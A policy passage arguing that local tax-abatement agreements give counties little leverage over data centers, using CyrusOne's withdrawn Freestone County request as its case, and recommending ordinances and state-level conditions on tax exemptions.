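Conditions attached to a tax break bind only a company that takes it. In June 2026, the data center operator CyrusOne withdrew its request for an abatement on the second phase of a project in Freestone County, Texas. Lloyd Lane, the county judge and head of the county government, said, "We no longer have any say in anything they do out there" (Schaefer, 2026, *CyrusOne Rescinds Tax Abatement Request… Commissioners Hear Concerns*). He told residents worried about noise, water and emissions that the abatement agreement had been the county's only way to influence the project.

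This is good for the county's budget. If CyrusOne builds the second phase, it will owe the full property tax, and the abatement will have proved unnecessary. But residents lose the protections an agreement might have contained. A tax break worth millions of dollars a year is also an expensive way to secure a noise limit, and a company can refuse the offer whenever the limit would cost it more than the tax.

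Rules on noise, water and closure therefore belong in ordinances that apply to every data center, where state law allows them. Officials interviewed by the federation likewise said that an agreement can add to an ordinance but can't fill a gap in zoning. Texas counties have little power to pass such ordinances, so Lane urged residents to contact the governor and their legislators.

The state has more leverage than the county because its tax break is usually worth more. In the campus example, the state's sales tax exemption has a present value of about $1.2 billion, compared with $324 million for the county's abatement. A company that would give up the abatement to avoid a noise limit might well accept the limit to keep the exemption. Pennsylvania's governor has issued an order that makes some state tax incentives depend on information about energy costs, community engagement and environmental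 protection. A legislature could go further and require each recipient to sign an enforceable agreement with its host county.
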